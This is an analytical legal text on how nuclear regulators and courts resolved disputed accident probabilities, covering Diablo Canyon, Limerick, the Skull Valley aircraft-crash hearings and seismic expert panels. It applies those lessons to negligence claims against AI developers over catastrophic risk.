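In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over nuclear regulation, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group approved of the method and thought the NRC should use it more. But it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the error bounds were "greatly understated," according to the D.C. Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984). In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's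 summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, though it did not give up the method.

The size of an expert's margin of error can decide a negligence case. Suppose B, who put the risk reduction at 1 in 10,000, claimed to be accurate within a factor of four. The highest figure in that range, 1 in 2,500, is still below the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000, so the whole range would clear the developer. If a reviewer showed that B could be wrong by a factor of thirty, the range would extend to about 1 in 333, which is above break-even, and B's testimony would no longer establish that the developer was not negligent.

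Two months after the NRC's statement, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The containment held, and very little radiation escaped. If American reactors had by then run for a combined 400 years, the chance of at least one melt in that time would have been about 2 percent at a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor, and about 18 percent at 1 in 2,000. The accident was evidence for a higher figure, though a single event can't show how much higher.

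### A low probability that nobody challenged

In *Carolina Environmental Study Group*, opponents of two reactors near Charlotte, North Carolina, argued that the Atomic Energy Commission had not properly considered the worst accidents in the environmental statement required by the National Environmental Policy Act. The Commission sorted possible accidents into nine classes. In a Class 9 accident, every safety system failed and the core was exposed to the air. The Commission acknowledged in its statement that the consequences could be severe but said the probability was so small that the risk was extremely low.

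The opponents emphasized the damage such an accident would do. The D.C. Circuit replied that neither damage nor probability alone is risk, but that an event can be so improbable that it is "almost totally unworthy of consideration." It upheld the license. The court didn't have to choose a figure from the range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, because the opponents had not challenged the Commission's finding of a low probability or the method behind it.

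Every expert agreed that the probability was "exceedingly low," but a court applying the Hand formula might still have had to choose a figure from the range. The 1957 report estimated that an accident at a reactor one-seventh the size of those near Charlotte could cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. Counting only the property, the expected loss would be $70,000 a year at the highest probability in the range and $7 a year at the lowest. A safeguard that eliminated the risk for $10,000 a year would therefore be worth its cost at the highest probability but not at the lowest.

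The ruling still applied after the evidence behind it changed. In the D.C. Circuit's *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), opponents of a Florida reactor pointed out that the Reactor Safety Study had found Class 9 accidents significantly more likely than the 1957 report had. The court accepted this but said it was "well settled" that the NRC didn't have to consider such accidents. It did not ask how much more likely they were, or mention that the Lewis group had criticized the study's figures three months earlier. Treating a low probability as a settled point of law saved the court from hearing the same argument again, but it also made new evidence irrelevant.

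### The zero-release assumption

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court explained why judges should be reluctant to reject an agency's estimates of risk. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that no radioactive waste would ever escape from permanent storage. The D.C. Circuit had objected that the NRC admitted it was uncertain about this but didn't let the uncertainty affect any licensing decision.

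The Supreme Court upheld the assumption. According to the Third Circuit's 1989 opinion in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the justices thought the NRC had examined the uncertainties carefully when it made the rule, and they considered the assumption reasonable when taken with the rule's other assumptions. They wrote that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science."

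A court that defers to an agency accepts a decision it might not have made itself, provided the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision rationally. An agency could therefore have adopted any of several figures and won. In a negligence case, by contrast, assuming that nothing would escape would mean that precautions against a leak do not reduce the risk, so the defendant could omit all of them.

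### Earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

Several years after construction began on the Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast, oil exploration revealed an earthquake fault less than three miles away. Regulators let construction continue while engineers re-examined the design. In September 1981, less than a week after the NRC had allowed the company to load fuel and run low-power tests, it emerged that designers had mistakenly reversed some blueprints. The NRC suspended the license, and engineers and other professionals spent more than two million hours checking and modifying the plant. An event tree built from the failure rates of pumps and valves wouldn't include a mistake like reversed blueprints, which can weaken several safeguards at once.

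The environmental statement for the plant did not discuss core melts in any detail. In 1980, after Three Mile Island, the NRC decided that future statements should, and a local group, Mothers for Peace, argued that the NRC should update this one too. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1984. It interpreted the new policy as a precaution and held that the NRC still regarded severe accidents as highly improbable, and would do so until its research showed otherwise. The Lewis group had said that nobody could tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so the court was resolving that uncertainty in the NRC's favor.

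The group also wanted a hearing about what would happen if an earthquake blocked the roads during an evacuation. The full D.C. Circuit took up this question in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986). Judge Robert Bork, writing for the majority, first put the chance of an earthquake coinciding with an accident it hadn't caused at one in several tens of millions. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Didn’t Need Diablo Quake Hearing, Court Says* quotes a passage that gives a higher probability, about 1 in 6.5 million, for both events occurring in the same week during the life of the plant.

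The higher figure can be reconstructed. The court put the chance of an earthquake of any size at 1 in 50 a year, which is about 1 in 2,600 a week. If a serious accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, the chance of at least one over 40 years is about 1 in 2,500. Multiplying 1 in 2,600 by 1 in 2,500 gives 1 in 6.5 million.

Multiplying the chance of an earthquake by the chance of an accident gives the chance of both only if the earthquake doesn't cause the accident. The majority relied on the NRC's finding that the plant could withstand the strongest earthquake anyone expected there, and it accepted the earlier panel's view that the chance of an earthquake causing an accident was effectively zero. According to the NRC, estimates of the chance of an earthquake that strong had typically been between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. If 1 in 100 of those earthquakes caused an accident,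 the chance of both happening over 40 years would be between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25,000. The very small figure in the opinion therefore depended mostly on the assumption that the plant would withstand the earthquake as designed.

The NRC won by five votes to four. Its rule required "reasonable assurance" that emergency measures would be adequate, and the majority thought the NRC could reasonably read the rule as not covering earthquakes. Judge Bork compared the danger to a meteorite strike and feared "licensing proceedings that never end." Judge Wald, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the NRC could now avoid applying its own rule by declaring an accident too unlikely to consider.

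### A precaution at Limerick

*Limerick Ecology Action* is closer to a negligence case because it concerned particular precautions. The Limerick plant is 25 miles from Philadelphia, and the NRC expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of it by 2000. A citizens' group wanted the NRC to consider design changes that would make a severe accident less harmful, such as a filtered vent for the containment building. The NRC refused because it had issued a general policy statement against discussing such changes in individual cases.

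The Third Circuit ruled for the group on this point. It reasoned that risk is the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity, so an equally probable accident poses a greater risk near Philadelphia than in a remote area, and a general policy couldn't account for that difference. The NRC's lawyers also argued that severe accidents, which the agency had spent $50 million studying, were too "remote and speculative" to need discussion. The court replied that the NRC itself had never found this and that its lawyers couldn't make the finding for it.

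NRC commissioner James Asselstine had cited an agency estimate of a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as bad as Three Mile Island within 20 years. That estimate covered the whole country, while the NRC's goal of keeping the chance of a large core melt below 1 in 10,000 a year applied to each plant. With 100 reactors, a 50 percent chance over 20 years works out at about 1 in 2,900 a year for each. That is more than three times the goal, although an accident like Three Mile Island could be less serious than a large core melt. Anyone applying the national figure to one plant has to convert it first, as with surveys of total AI risk.

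The group lost its argument about sabotage. The NRC said that nobody could yet calculate the probability of sabotage, and the court deferred to that judgment because the group had proposed no workable method. The group's supporters had shown that insiders sabotaged plants at least eleven times between 1971 and 1981, but the NRC's boards thought this wasn't enough. Judge Anthony Scirica dissented on this point because he found nothing in the law that let the NRC ignore a risk it couldn't quantify.

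### Rival calculations and terrorism

In the D.C. Circuit's *Orange County v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2002), a North Carolina county opposed a plan to store more used fuel at a nuclear plant. The county, the NRC's staff and the power company each calculated the risk of an accident. The NRC compared the calculations and concluded that the chance was too remote to require a full evidentiary hearing. The court upheld that conclusion in a few sentences, mainly for the reasons the NRC had given. The court did not explain in its judgment why one calculation was better than another, so the case is little help to a trial judge choosing among three experts.

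Mothers for Peace did better in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Ninth Circuit, 2006). The NRC had refused to consider terrorism when it reviewed a plan to store used fuel at Diablo Canyon. It argued that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision, that nobody could determine the risk, that the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was unsuitable for handling security secrets.

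The court rejected all four reasons as grounds for a blanket refusal. It pointed out that even without a numerical probability, the NRC could study how terrorists might attack, which parts of the plant were vulnerable and how much radiation might escape. The group wanted a study of the likely range of effects, so its request wasn't for a worst-case analysis. Whether environmental law covers terrorism was mainly a legal question, so the judges gave the NRC less deference than they would have on a technical one.

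They also found it hard to believe that the NRC considered attacks remote and speculative when it was conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against them. The Department of Justice replied in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that taking precautions against a very improbable event doesn't make the event more likely. That is true, but the amount someone spends on a precaution can be evidence of how large they believed the risk was. If an AI developer paid $20 million for a safeguard only to avoid a $100 billion loss, it presumably thought the safeguard would reduce the probability of that loss by at least 1 in 5,000. But a developer may also pay for a safeguard for other reasons, such as reassuring customers.

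The government mainly argued that the NRC would no more cause a terrorist attack than the buyer of a valuable watch causes its theft. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2009 the Third Circuit sided with the NRC in a dispute over a possible aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, holding that renewing the plant's license was not a close enough cause of such an attack. The two appeals courts therefore disagreed about the law rather than about how likely terrorism was. The NRC studied terrorism at Diablo Canyon, as the Ninth Circuit had required, and again found no significant environmental effect. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2011.

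### Probability and consequences together

In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the NRC's conclusion that plants could safely store used fuel for 60 years after they closed. The NRC had found that a fire in a storage pool was very unlikely and had not studied how much damage one would do. The court held that an agency must normally examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences. It can omit the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero, and the NRC hadn't shown that.

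The NRC had also relied on the fact that past leaks from the pools had done little harm. The court objected that this didn't show what would happen over the following decades. An AI developer would face a similar objection if it argued that its earlier releases had been harmless.

For a court using the Hand formula, this decision is a better guide than *Carolina Environmental Study Group*. A low probability can justify omitting a precaution, but only after the court has compared that probability with the size of the loss. If the loss were more than $50 trillion, A's risk reduction of 1 in 1,000,000 would be enough to require a $50 million precaution.

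### Deference since 2024

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, so the NRC can no longer expect them to defer to its view on whether a law requires it to consider terrorism. But the decision did not end deference to agencies' findings of fact, which include most estimates of an accident's probability.

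Bork's opinion about earthquakes relied on a different kind of deference, to an agency's interpretation of its own rule. The Supreme Court narrowed this deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). A court today would first have to decide whether the words "reasonable assurance" were genuinely ambiguous, and it might agree with the dissenters.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let Diablo Canyon stay open beyond its 40-year license while the NRC considered a renewal. The NRC had found "no undue risk" because the plant would operate as before and inspections would continue. It relied on these reasons instead of a new accident probability because it was judging a change to a filing deadline. *Loper Bright*, decided two months later, would probably not have changed the part of the decision about risk.

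The Supreme Court strengthened another kind of deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a proposed oil railroad in Utah. It held that courts must defer substantially to agencies on how broadly and deeply to study a project's environmental effects, and said that a flaw in the study doesn't necessarily invalidate the project's approval. Opponents would now find it harder to win cases like *Limerick Ecology Action* and *New York v. NRC*, although an agency must still give a reasonable explanation.

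### Reviewing a figure and finding one

The courts in these cases asked whether an agency had reasoned adequately, but a negligence court must decide for itself whether the developer took enough care. If a regulator heard A, B and C and explained why it adopted B's 1 in 10,000, an appeals court might well uphold that choice. It might equally uphold C's 1 in 100 if the regulator had chosen that figure and explained it well. A jury can't accept both figures, because the developer was negligent under one and not under the other.

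A developer therefore can't cite *Carolina Environmental Study Group* or *Orange County* as proof that judges found a severe accident improbable. The judges found only that the regulators could reasonably think so. Even if a regulator had approved B's figure for the developer's own system, most states would treat compliance with the regulator's requirements as evidence of reasonable care, not as conclusive proof. The developer's own estimate would deserve no deference, since the developer is a party to the case.

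Plaintiffs suing an AI developer for negligence have an easier standard to meet than the nuclear plants' opponents did. They need to show only that the developer was more likely than not negligent, while the opponents had to show that an agency had acted unreasonably or broken the law. But the opponents could win without offering a better probability if they exposed a gap in the agency's reasoning, as they did over the design changes at Limerick. Exposing even many gaps in an AI developer's risk assessment might not be enough, because the developer could still defeat the claim if the precaution it omitted wasn't worth its cost.

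The rule against reasons invented later also doesn't apply in negligence cases. The NRC's lawyers couldn't defend the Limerick decision with a finding the agency had never made. In a negligence case, the court compares the developer's conduct with that of a reasonable developer, so the developer's lawyers may argue that the precaution wasn't worth taking even if nobody at the company considered the question. They would need an expert who could support that calculation with what people knew before the release.

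Hearings inside the NRC are more like trials, because its licensing boards sometimes have to decide for themselves between experts' figures. One board did this in a dispute about the chance of a military aircraft crashing into stored fuel.

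## How nuclear regulators settled disputed probabilities

In 1997 a group of electric utilities called Private Fuel Storage asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a license to store used reactor fuel on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, about 50 miles from Salt Lake City. The fuel would sit above ground in up to 4,000 concrete and steel casks. F-16 fighter jets from Hill Air Force Base flew down the valley thousands of times a year on their way to a training range. Utah argued that a jet might crash into the casks, and three judges on an NRC licensing board had to decide how likely that was.

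### The threshold and the formula

The NRC's commissioners chose the threshold before the trial. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision (Regarding “Credible Accidents”)* (2003), the utilities could ignore any accident with a chance of less than 1 in a million a year. The commissioners set this limit higher than the 1 in 10 million used for nuclear power plants because they thought an accident at a storage site would do less harm. The judges could therefore concentrate on how large the risk was, without deciding how much risk was acceptable.

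All sides accepted a formula that the NRC's staff had used for many years:

P = C × N × A ÷ w,

where P is the yearly chance of a crash into the site, C is the number of crashes per mile flown, N is the number of flights a year, A is the site's effective area in square miles, and w is the width of the airway in miles. Multiplying C by N gives the expected crashes per mile of route. Dividing by w spreads them evenly across the airway, and multiplying by A gives the share that would hit the site.

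| Input | Utilities | Utah | NRC staff | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 million miles | 2.736 | 4.10 | 2.736 | 2.736 |
| Flights a year | 5,870 | 7,040 | 3,520 | 7,040 |
| Area (square miles) | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 |
| Airway width (miles) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Yearly chance of a crash into the site | 2.15 in a million | 7.72 in a million | 1.29 in a million | 4.29 in a million |

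The board ruled on each input separately. Utah wanted a crash rate from the F-16's whole service life, because new and aging aircraft tend to crash more often. The board used the utilities' rate, which covered 1989 to 1998, because the records showed no increase in the crash rate as the F-16 aged. It accepted Utah's higher number of flights, partly because the formula's official guidance calls for cautious inputs. It also found that pilots kept away from the mountains on one side and restricted airspace on the other, which left about six miles of the valley in regular use.

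The NRC's staff had counted only half the flights, reasoning that the jets on the far side of each formation were no danger to the site. The board pointed out that anyone who leaves out those jets must also leave out the part of the airway they fly in, which halves both the number of flights (N) and the width of the airway (w) and so leaves the estimated probability unchanged.

The arithmetic mean of the three sides' results was 3.72 in a million, close to the board's figure. But averaging would have kept the staff's mistake, which the board could find and remove because it looked at the inputs.

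### Would the pilots steer away?

Every figure in the table is above the threshold, so the utilities needed another factor. They argued that most pilots would steer a failing jet away from the casks before ejecting. They estimated that the pilot would still have control in 90 percent of crashes and would avoid the site in 95 percent of those. That would prevent 85.5 percent of the crashes into the site and reduce the board's figure from 4.29 in a million to 0.62 in a million.

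The board accepted the utilities' claim that the pilot would keep control in 90 percent of such crashes, though it thought the evidence only narrowly favored them. The utilities' experts had read the Air Force's accident reports and found 61 crashes that could have happened in conditions like those in Skull Valley. The pilot had kept control in 58 of them, or 95 percent.

The other figure came from the judgment of three retired Air Force officers, who had settled on 95 percent before reading the accident reports. None of them had ever ejected from a plane. They offered 15 of the more than 120 reports as examples of pilots avoiding something on the ground. Utah responded with testimony from Colonel Frank Bernard, who had spent so long trying to fix his engine that he ejected only 170 feet above the ground. The Air Force had made a training video about his mistake. The board also found 40 reports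 of accidents in which pilots had made errors, often under less stress.

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board concluded that the utilities had not proved the 95 percent figure. It warned that honest experts can reach badly skewed conclusions when they overlook evidence from other perspectives and nobody can check their estimate by measurement.

The board then gave the utilities no credit for pilots steering away from the site, although it accepted that pilots would generally try. This didn't change the result. With the board's other inputs, pilots still in control of their aircraft would have had to avoid the site more than 85 percent of the time to bring the risk below 1 in a million. A British study had suggested they would avoid it about 50 percent of the time, which would have left the risk at about 2.4 in a million.

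The staff said it had tested a twentyfold range for this factor and found that it made little difference. But that range was a pilot failure rate of 1 to 20 percent, so the success rate never fell below 80 percent. An expert on AI risk could give the same false impression by testing a wide range of estimates that leaves out the values that would change the verdict.

The utilities that wanted to build the site had the burden of proof, so weak evidence about the pilots counted against them. In a negligence case, weak evidence for C's estimate would instead help the developer.

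The staff also argued that 1 in a million was only a rough guide and that a risk as high as 5 in a million should pass. The board rejected this because, if the limit were that flexible, Utah could equally argue that a risk slightly below 1 in a million should fail. The board thought a result near the limit was a reason to examine the danger more closely, and it blocked the license for the time being.

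### Would a cask break?

The utilities then tried to show that most crashes would release no radiation. Each cask had more than two feet of concrete between steel shells, with the fuel in a sealed steel canister inside. The board heard 20 expert witnesses over 16 days in 2004, behind closed doors because terrorists could have used the evidence.

The public version of the result is in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum* (2005). Engineers had used experiments and computer simulations to find a speed and angle of impact at which the canister would survive. Other witnesses compared these with the speeds and angles of past F-16 crashes. Two of the three judges concluded that at least 80 percent of crashes into the site would leave the canister intact. The yearly chance of a breach was therefore at most

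4.29 in a million × 20 percent ≈ 0.86 in a million,

which met the standard.

If 24 percent of crashes would have breached a canister instead of 20 percent, the risk would have been above the limit. The two judges acknowledged that this margin was small, but they listed four reasons why the true risk was probably lower, without quantifying any of them. For example, a jet might strike a cask off-center, or break up as it skidded along the ground. They also thought the pilots' ability to steer away deserved some credit after all.

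Judge Peter Lam dissented. According to the majority's summary, he thought there were too many gaps in the crash data, the statistical methods and the knowledge of how stainless steel permanently deforms. So the judges disagreed about whether the same evidence was good enough, even though everyone accepted the formula and the threshold had been fixed in advance.

The commissioners rejected Utah's final appeals that September and voted 3 to 1 to authorize the license (NRC, 2005), but the utilities never built the site.

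### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

The Skull Valley judges had plenty of data from flight paths and crash records. Regulators had a harder problem with earthquakes in the central and eastern United States, where strong ones are rare. In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, each asked experts to help estimate the seismic hazard at nuclear plants, meaning the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength.

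According to the NRC, the mean hazard differed significantly between the two studies, and so did the experts' assessments within each study. Livermore's means were generally much higher, but the two studies' medians were closer together. One of Livermore's five experts on ground shaking used a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did, which greatly raised the mean at many sites, just as C's figure raises the mean in the example case.

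### The seismic committee's procedure

The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to find a better way of using experts. The committee deliberated for four years, according to *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009). Its most important conclusion was that hazard studies usually reached different results because of how people had run them, not because of technical differences. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) sets out the committee's recommended procedure.

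The committee separated the role of proponent from that of evaluator. A proponent explains and defends a particular model, often one they developed. An evaluator considers every credible model and decides how well the data support each. A scientist can do both jobs at different times, but an evaluator must be willing to give their own model a low weight.

The NRC describes four levels of study, which become more complex and expensive from Level 1 to Level 4. At Level 1 a small team relies mainly on published research. Levels 3 and 4 include workshops, and a typical study has three:

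1. The participants agree on which questions matter most and what data are available.
2. Proponents present their models and challenge each other while the evaluators listen and ask questions.
3. The evaluators present a draft, show which of their choices affect the hazard most, and respond to criticism.

The evaluators then weight each model they consider defensible and calculate the hazard under every combination. This produces a distribution of possible hazards, from which anyone can take a mean, a median or a high percentile. A defensible model stays in even if it is extreme, but support from one expert in five doesn't automatically give it a fifth of the weight. Peer reviewers follow the study from the beginning, so they can object to a missing model or an unexplained weight in time for it to be fixed.

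### Criticisms and revisions

A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the committee's report. The panel thought the report's most important message was that a study improves when its organizers choose experts carefully and run the discussions well. A study that follows every step can therefore still be poor if the wrong people take part.

The panel also reported the committee's claim that a second group following its procedures should get a similar answer. That answer could still be wrong. After a Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear plants gave much higher hazards than earlier work, an engineer at one of the plants argued that the method had exaggerated the uncertainty and so overstated the hazard. This concern is reasonable if regulators rely on the mean.

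The committee originally wanted the final distribution to represent what informed specialists as a group would believe if they had all taken part in the study. Users found it hard to estimate the views of a hypothetical group. Under later guidance, the distribution should instead represent the range of technically defensible interpretations, which evaluators can justify from data and models. The guidance also allows Level 3, in which one team builds a joint model, as an alternative to Level 4, in which several evaluators build their own.

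In 2012 the three organizations that had sponsored the committee published a joint Level 3 model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, to replace the models in the two rival studies. This is good evidence that the procedure can produce a figure that regulators and industry will both use, though it doesn't show that the figure is right.

### What a court could borrow

A judge deciding the example case without a jury could rule on each input and give reasons, as the Skull Valley board did. The judge could also settle the break-even probability before hearing A, B and C. That would make it harder to adjust the standard to fit whichever expert seemed most convincing.

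The seismic committee's division of roles would suit a court-appointed panel, with A, B and C as the proponents and the panelists as the evaluators. The panel could hold its workshops in front of both sides' lawyers and publish a draft for them to criticize before the trial. The panel would have to show which assumptions decide the case, and the reviewers could check that it had taken A's arguments as seriously as C's.

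The panel would still have to choose the weights, and if it used the mean, a change of a few percentage points in C's weight could decide the case. Seismologists can base that choice partly on how well each model of ground shaking matches recordings of real earthquakes. They also know that earthquakes usually become about ten times rarer with each additional point of magnitude, so they can use frequent small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones will happen. Nobody has found a similar rule connecting minor AI failures with catastrophes, and AI systems can change much faster than geological faults.

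The Skull Valley judges had even more evidence to work with. F-16s had crashed often enough to give a crash rate per mile, and engineers could calculate how steel and concrete would respond to an impact. The three sides' results from the formula differed by a factor of six, while A's and C's risk reductions differ by a factor of 10,000. The judges gave no credit for the one important input that depended on opinion alone, and C's estimate of the total risk would depend much more on opinion than on measurement.

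Both procedures were also slow. The Skull Valley case took eight years from the application to the commissioners' final vote. A court could wait that long because the release would already have happened, but the victims would be waiting for compensation. The panel would also have to rely only on what people could have known at the time of the release, which would be difficult after several years of new research.

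## Deciding without an agreed figure

A court that can't settle how much the precaution reduced the risk may still be able to reach a verdict. It could look for a question that A, B and C would all answer the same way, examine how reliable the experts are, or take a figure from an insurer. A legislature could go further and make the developer prove that it took enough care, or make it pay whether or not it was careless. Most of these approaches avoid the disputed probability at one step, but it still matters at another.

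### Working backwards from the cost

Richard Posner proposed a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One* that Posner divided yearly spending on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability that the spending implies. If the best estimate of the real probability is much higher, people should probably spend more.

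The method works well for asteroids. When Posner wrote, governments were spending about $4 million a year on the danger. He put the loss from an asteroid two kilometers wide at $3 quadrillion, so the spending implied a yearly chance of about 1 in 750 million. Asteroids of one to two kilometers hit the Earth once every 100,000 to one million years. Even the lowest rate in that range is far above 1 in 750 million, so nobody has to choose a figure within it.

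Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, reasoned similarly about tsunamis. If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, the average is 2,500 deaths a year. A warning system of moderate cost would then be worthwhile at any reasonable value of life, but moving everyone away from the coast usually wouldn't be.

The method was less useful for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that its collisions could create "strangelets," particles that might convert the Earth into a small, dense sphere. Parson supposes that avoiding this danger cost about $1 million a year, and Posner put the loss at $600 trillion. Together, these figures imply a yearly chance of 1 in 600 million. Two teams of physicists had calculated upper limits for the real chance, which ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion depending on their assumptions. The implied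 probability was inside that range, so the comparison could not show whether avoiding the danger was worth the cost.

The example case has the same problem. Working backwards from the cost narrows the question to whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the break-even point, but the experts' figures fall on both sides of it.

Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the problem by arguing that the defendant should have taken a cheaper precaution. If a $60,000 change would have reduced the risk as much as the extra testing, omitting it was negligent even on A's figure. Such changes are hard to find, because most cheap ones would have reduced the risk by less.

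A court should also apply the method only to the precaution. Parson points out that Posner compared total spending with total risk, which can mislead if spending does little good. Suppose the remaining probability P falls as spending E rises, according to

P = k × E⁻ᵃ,

where k is a constant and a measures how well spending works. Total cost is lowest when

E ÷ L = a × P,

where L is the loss. Suppose the developer has spent $500 million on safety and the remaining risk of the $100 billion loss is 1 in 10. Posner's ratio is 1 in 200, which makes the spending look twenty times too small. But if a is 0.05, doubling the budget would cut the risk by only about 3 percent, and $500 million is exactly the right amount.

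### Examining the experts

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and they sued in several countries. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), they asked a federal court in Hawaii to make the US government, which had helped pay for the collider, study its environmental effects. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists," but she dismissed the case because the government's part in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction.

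Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) asks how a judge could have decided whether the collider was safe. He thinks the usual tools fail because nobody could test the black hole theory without risking the Earth, and general acceptance among particle physicists means little when their own experiment is in dispute. He finds cost-benefit analysis no more helpful, because changing the assumptions can reverse the result. Posner had calculated that the Brookhaven collider would lose society $100 million. When Johnson raised its yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion.

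He proposes that judges examine how likely the experts are to be wrong, rather than the physics itself. The table applies his four possible sources of error to expert A.

| Possible source of error | What a judge could examine in the example case |
|---|---|
| The theory is wrong | How new A's theory is, and how often researchers have revised it |
| The work contains mistakes | Whether anyone independent has checked A's data, code and calculations |
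| People fooled themselves without meaning to | Whether the developer listened to employees who doubted that the system was safe |
| People had something to gain | Who pays A, and what A would lose by giving a high figure |

Judges are used to questions like these, which can matter more than the technical ones. As Johnson notes, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle.

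Johnson found that physicists kept changing their reasons for thinking that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider were no danger. In 1999 they said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 new theories implied that the collider could. In 2003 physicists relied on the prediction that such black holes would evaporate, but a leading expert on evaporation questioned it in 2004. By 2008 they were relying partly on observations of white dwarfs, which are dense stars. Johnson thought the white dwarf argument was too new to justify complete confidence, but he took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

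A defender of the physicists could reply that science should work by replacing weak arguments with stronger ones. The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe. That doesn't prove the early assurances were sound, because a bad argument for safety can have a true conclusion.

The approach is most useful when an expert claims that a risk is almost zero. A's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 depends on A's reasoning being right. If there is a 5 percent chance that the reasoning is wrong, and C's figure would be right in that case, the expected risk reduction is about 1 in 2,000, which is the break-even probability. A judge who found that A's theory was two years old and that nobody had checked the work could reasonably put the chance of error above 5 percent.

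But the judge needed C's figure to do that calculation, and C's theory might be just as new. Examining the experts shows how far to trust each one, but it doesn't give the judge a probability to use when that trust is too low. Motives are more mixed in AI than they were at the collider. An AI developer's employee who warns of catastrophe is usually speaking against a financial interest, which makes the warning more credible, while a researcher whose grants depend on public concern about AI has a financial incentive to warn.

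Johnson was mainly concerned with injunctions, court orders that could stop an activity before it did harm. Kang (2026) asks whether anyone can sue over AI before a disaster. The best precedent for such a suit is probably *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946). A railroad feared that a mine would cause a landslide onto its trains, and equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The Sixth Circuit thought the odds were against a disaster but ruled for the railroad, because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

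Taken literally, that rule would stop the trains as well as the mine. The Supreme Court has since made such orders harder to get, holding in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. C's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe might not meet that standard.

### What an insurer would charge

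Grossman, Cearley and Cole argue for relying on insurance markets. Their argument is appealing because insurance prices could give a court an estimate from insurers, who lose money if they are wrong.

Suppose an insurer would have charged the developer $30 million for $10 billion of cover without the extra testing, and $24 million with it. The $6 million discount suggests that the testing reduces the risk by about 1 in 1,667, just above break-even. But premiums also include the insurer's expenses and profit. If those account for a third of the price, the discount reflects only $4 million of expected claims, and the risk reduction is 1 in 2,500, just below break-even. The court would therefore need to know how the insurer set its price.

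The insurance coverage is also too small. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Weil said that current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. An insurer with that limit loses the same amount in a $10 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so its premium doesn't show how likely the larger loss is. With no past catastrophes to study, the insurer's staff would have to consult people like A, B and C.

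In a negligence case, the price of liability insurance also depends partly on what the insurer expects courts to do, because it pays only if a court finds the developer liable. If the insurer expected courts to accept A's figure, it would charge very little, and the developer could then present the low price as evidence that A was right.

Weil would use insurance differently, as a condition for releasing a system. In the AXRP interview, he suggests that a regulator decide how much cover each system needs and let the developer release it if an insurer will sell that much at an affordable price. A developer whose managers dismissed the danger would then have to satisfy a more cautious insurer. A court wouldn't have to work out a probability from the premium, but the approach works only up to the largest loss that insurers will cover.

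### Making the developer prove its case

Plaintiffs ordinarily have to prove breach, but a legislature or a state's highest court could require the developer to prove that the precaution wasn't worth its cost. The main argument for doing so is that the developer has the system, the test results and the internal records.

The change would matter less than it seems when there is evidence on both sides. The jurors might find A, B and C equally believable. The developer would then win if the jurors asked whether the risk reduction was probably above break-even, and lose if they averaged the figures, regardless of who had the burden.

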